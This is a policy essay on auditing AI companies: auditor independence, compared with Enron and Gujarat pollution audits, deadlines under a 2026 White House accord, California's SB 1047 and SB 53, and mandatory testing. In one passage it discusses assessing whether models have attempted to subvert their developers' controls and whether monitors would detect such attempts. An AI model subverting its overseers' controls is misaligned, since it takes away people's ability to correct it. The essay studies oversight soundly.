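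Financial auditing faced a crisis of independence when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Arthur Andersen stood to lose both if it upset Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit and required the partner in charge to rotate every five years. It gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring and paying the auditor, though the money still comes from the audited company. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms.

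Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which is stricter than the rule for accountants. But OpenAI pays for computing, approves each team member and decides on any further access. An assessor that depends on a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if unpaid. Goodfire's independence is more questionable. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work.

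An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid can make audits more accurate. Factories there used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit.

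An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund, although it would have few qualified assessors to choose from. The rechecks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same chimney and compare the readings. A second assessor of an AI model could rerun a test, but could offer only a second opinion on a claim that the model's risk is "low".

### Hiring auditors before there are standards

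President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. A company that misses the date faces no penalty. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*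 that the companies also have a January date for board reviews.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. A company can't easily choose an auditor with the right expertise if it doesn't know what the auditor will have to check. The month's gap does little harm by itself, since a serious audit would take longer than that. The promise may also be easy to keep, because Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI already presents its four embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

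Even once the standards exist, they will cover only a company's internal controls, such as who may approve a release and who must respond when a monitor raises an alarm. An auditor can check these reliably. But a company could have excellent controls, follow them exactly and still approve a model that causes serious harm, because the people who approved it underestimated the risk.

Accountants' professional rules don't allow them to give an opinion, such as that a company's accounts are fair, without suitable criteria to judge against. When there are no such criteria, they can instead carry out "agreed-upon procedures", in which they take specified steps and report what they found without judging whether it is good enough.

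An auditor could pick 50 alarms at random from an AI company's monitoring system and report that staff investigated 46 of them within a day. Customers, insurers and regulators could use that figure and compare it with another company's. If the auditor instead certified that the monitoring was "adequate", they would learn mainly that the auditor was satisfied with it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the enthusiasm for auditing is premature. Companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, so the evidence needs to be public. Heavy redaction makes standards difficult to develop, because other researchers can't learn from METR's assessment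 of Anthropic how to improve the next one.

Apollo's work at OpenAI is a step towards claims that someone can check. OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to assess. One is that models haven't attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would refute. Another is that the reasoning behind such an attempt "would be detectable". This claim needs a detection rate before anyone can verify it, because a monitor that catches 60 percent of attempts and one that catches 99.9 percent both make them detectable in some sense.

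### Acting early or waiting

Any government that wants to require more checking can write a rule now, which may be a mistake, or wait for better methods, by which time several generations of models might have come out. Bengio and colleagues describe this evidence dilemma but deliberately make no policy recommendations for resolving it.

California has debated the dilemma since 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

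Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. SB 53 followed three months later.

So far California has trusted AI companies more than it has verified their claims. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". If the state can't check what companies disclose, it will learn little about which of their claims are true.

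In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments neglect real risks when they require a very high standard of evidence before regulating. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own models, so a government that insists on proof gives them a reason not to produce that evidence.

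Suppose a rule would cost £10 million a year and would prevent £100 million a year in harm if a suspected danger is real. It is worth having once the probability of the danger exceeds 10 percent. A government that waited until it was 95 percent sure could leave people exposed for years when it already had good reason to act.

The same arithmetic explains the fear of premature rules. If a rule has only a one in five chance of preventing the harm, because its drafters misunderstood how the harm would happen, the government should be at least 50 percent sure of the danger before adopting it. It should be surer still if the rule would be hard to repeal. Newsom's objection has also turned out to be reasonable. SB 1047 would have used the same compute threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the Claude models the company released in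 2026 were below it.

Both sides can support rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with these, for example by requiring developers to document their risks and give outsiders access. A badly designed rule of this kind would waste some of companies' time on paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban could keep a useful model from millions of people. But a disclosure rule doesn't stop a dangerous release, so the argument for it is weaker if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

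Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Governments would set safety and robustness standards and use the results to decide which models may proceed and with what safeguards. Microsoft also wants legislation that authorizes governments in advance to respond in stages, from demanding information to restricting access to computing power. It recommends building on practices already emerging in the industry, which would save time but would also mean that companies had helped write the tests they have to pass.

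Mandatory testing would solve the UK institute's problem of access, but it would also force governments to decide what should happen when a test is inconclusive. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective, so it can't sell one whose trials are inconclusive. Under SB 53, an AI company can release a model after an inconclusive test as long as it follows its own framework. Inconclusive results will be common, since even 1,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent. The rule for handling them could therefore decide more releases than the test results do.
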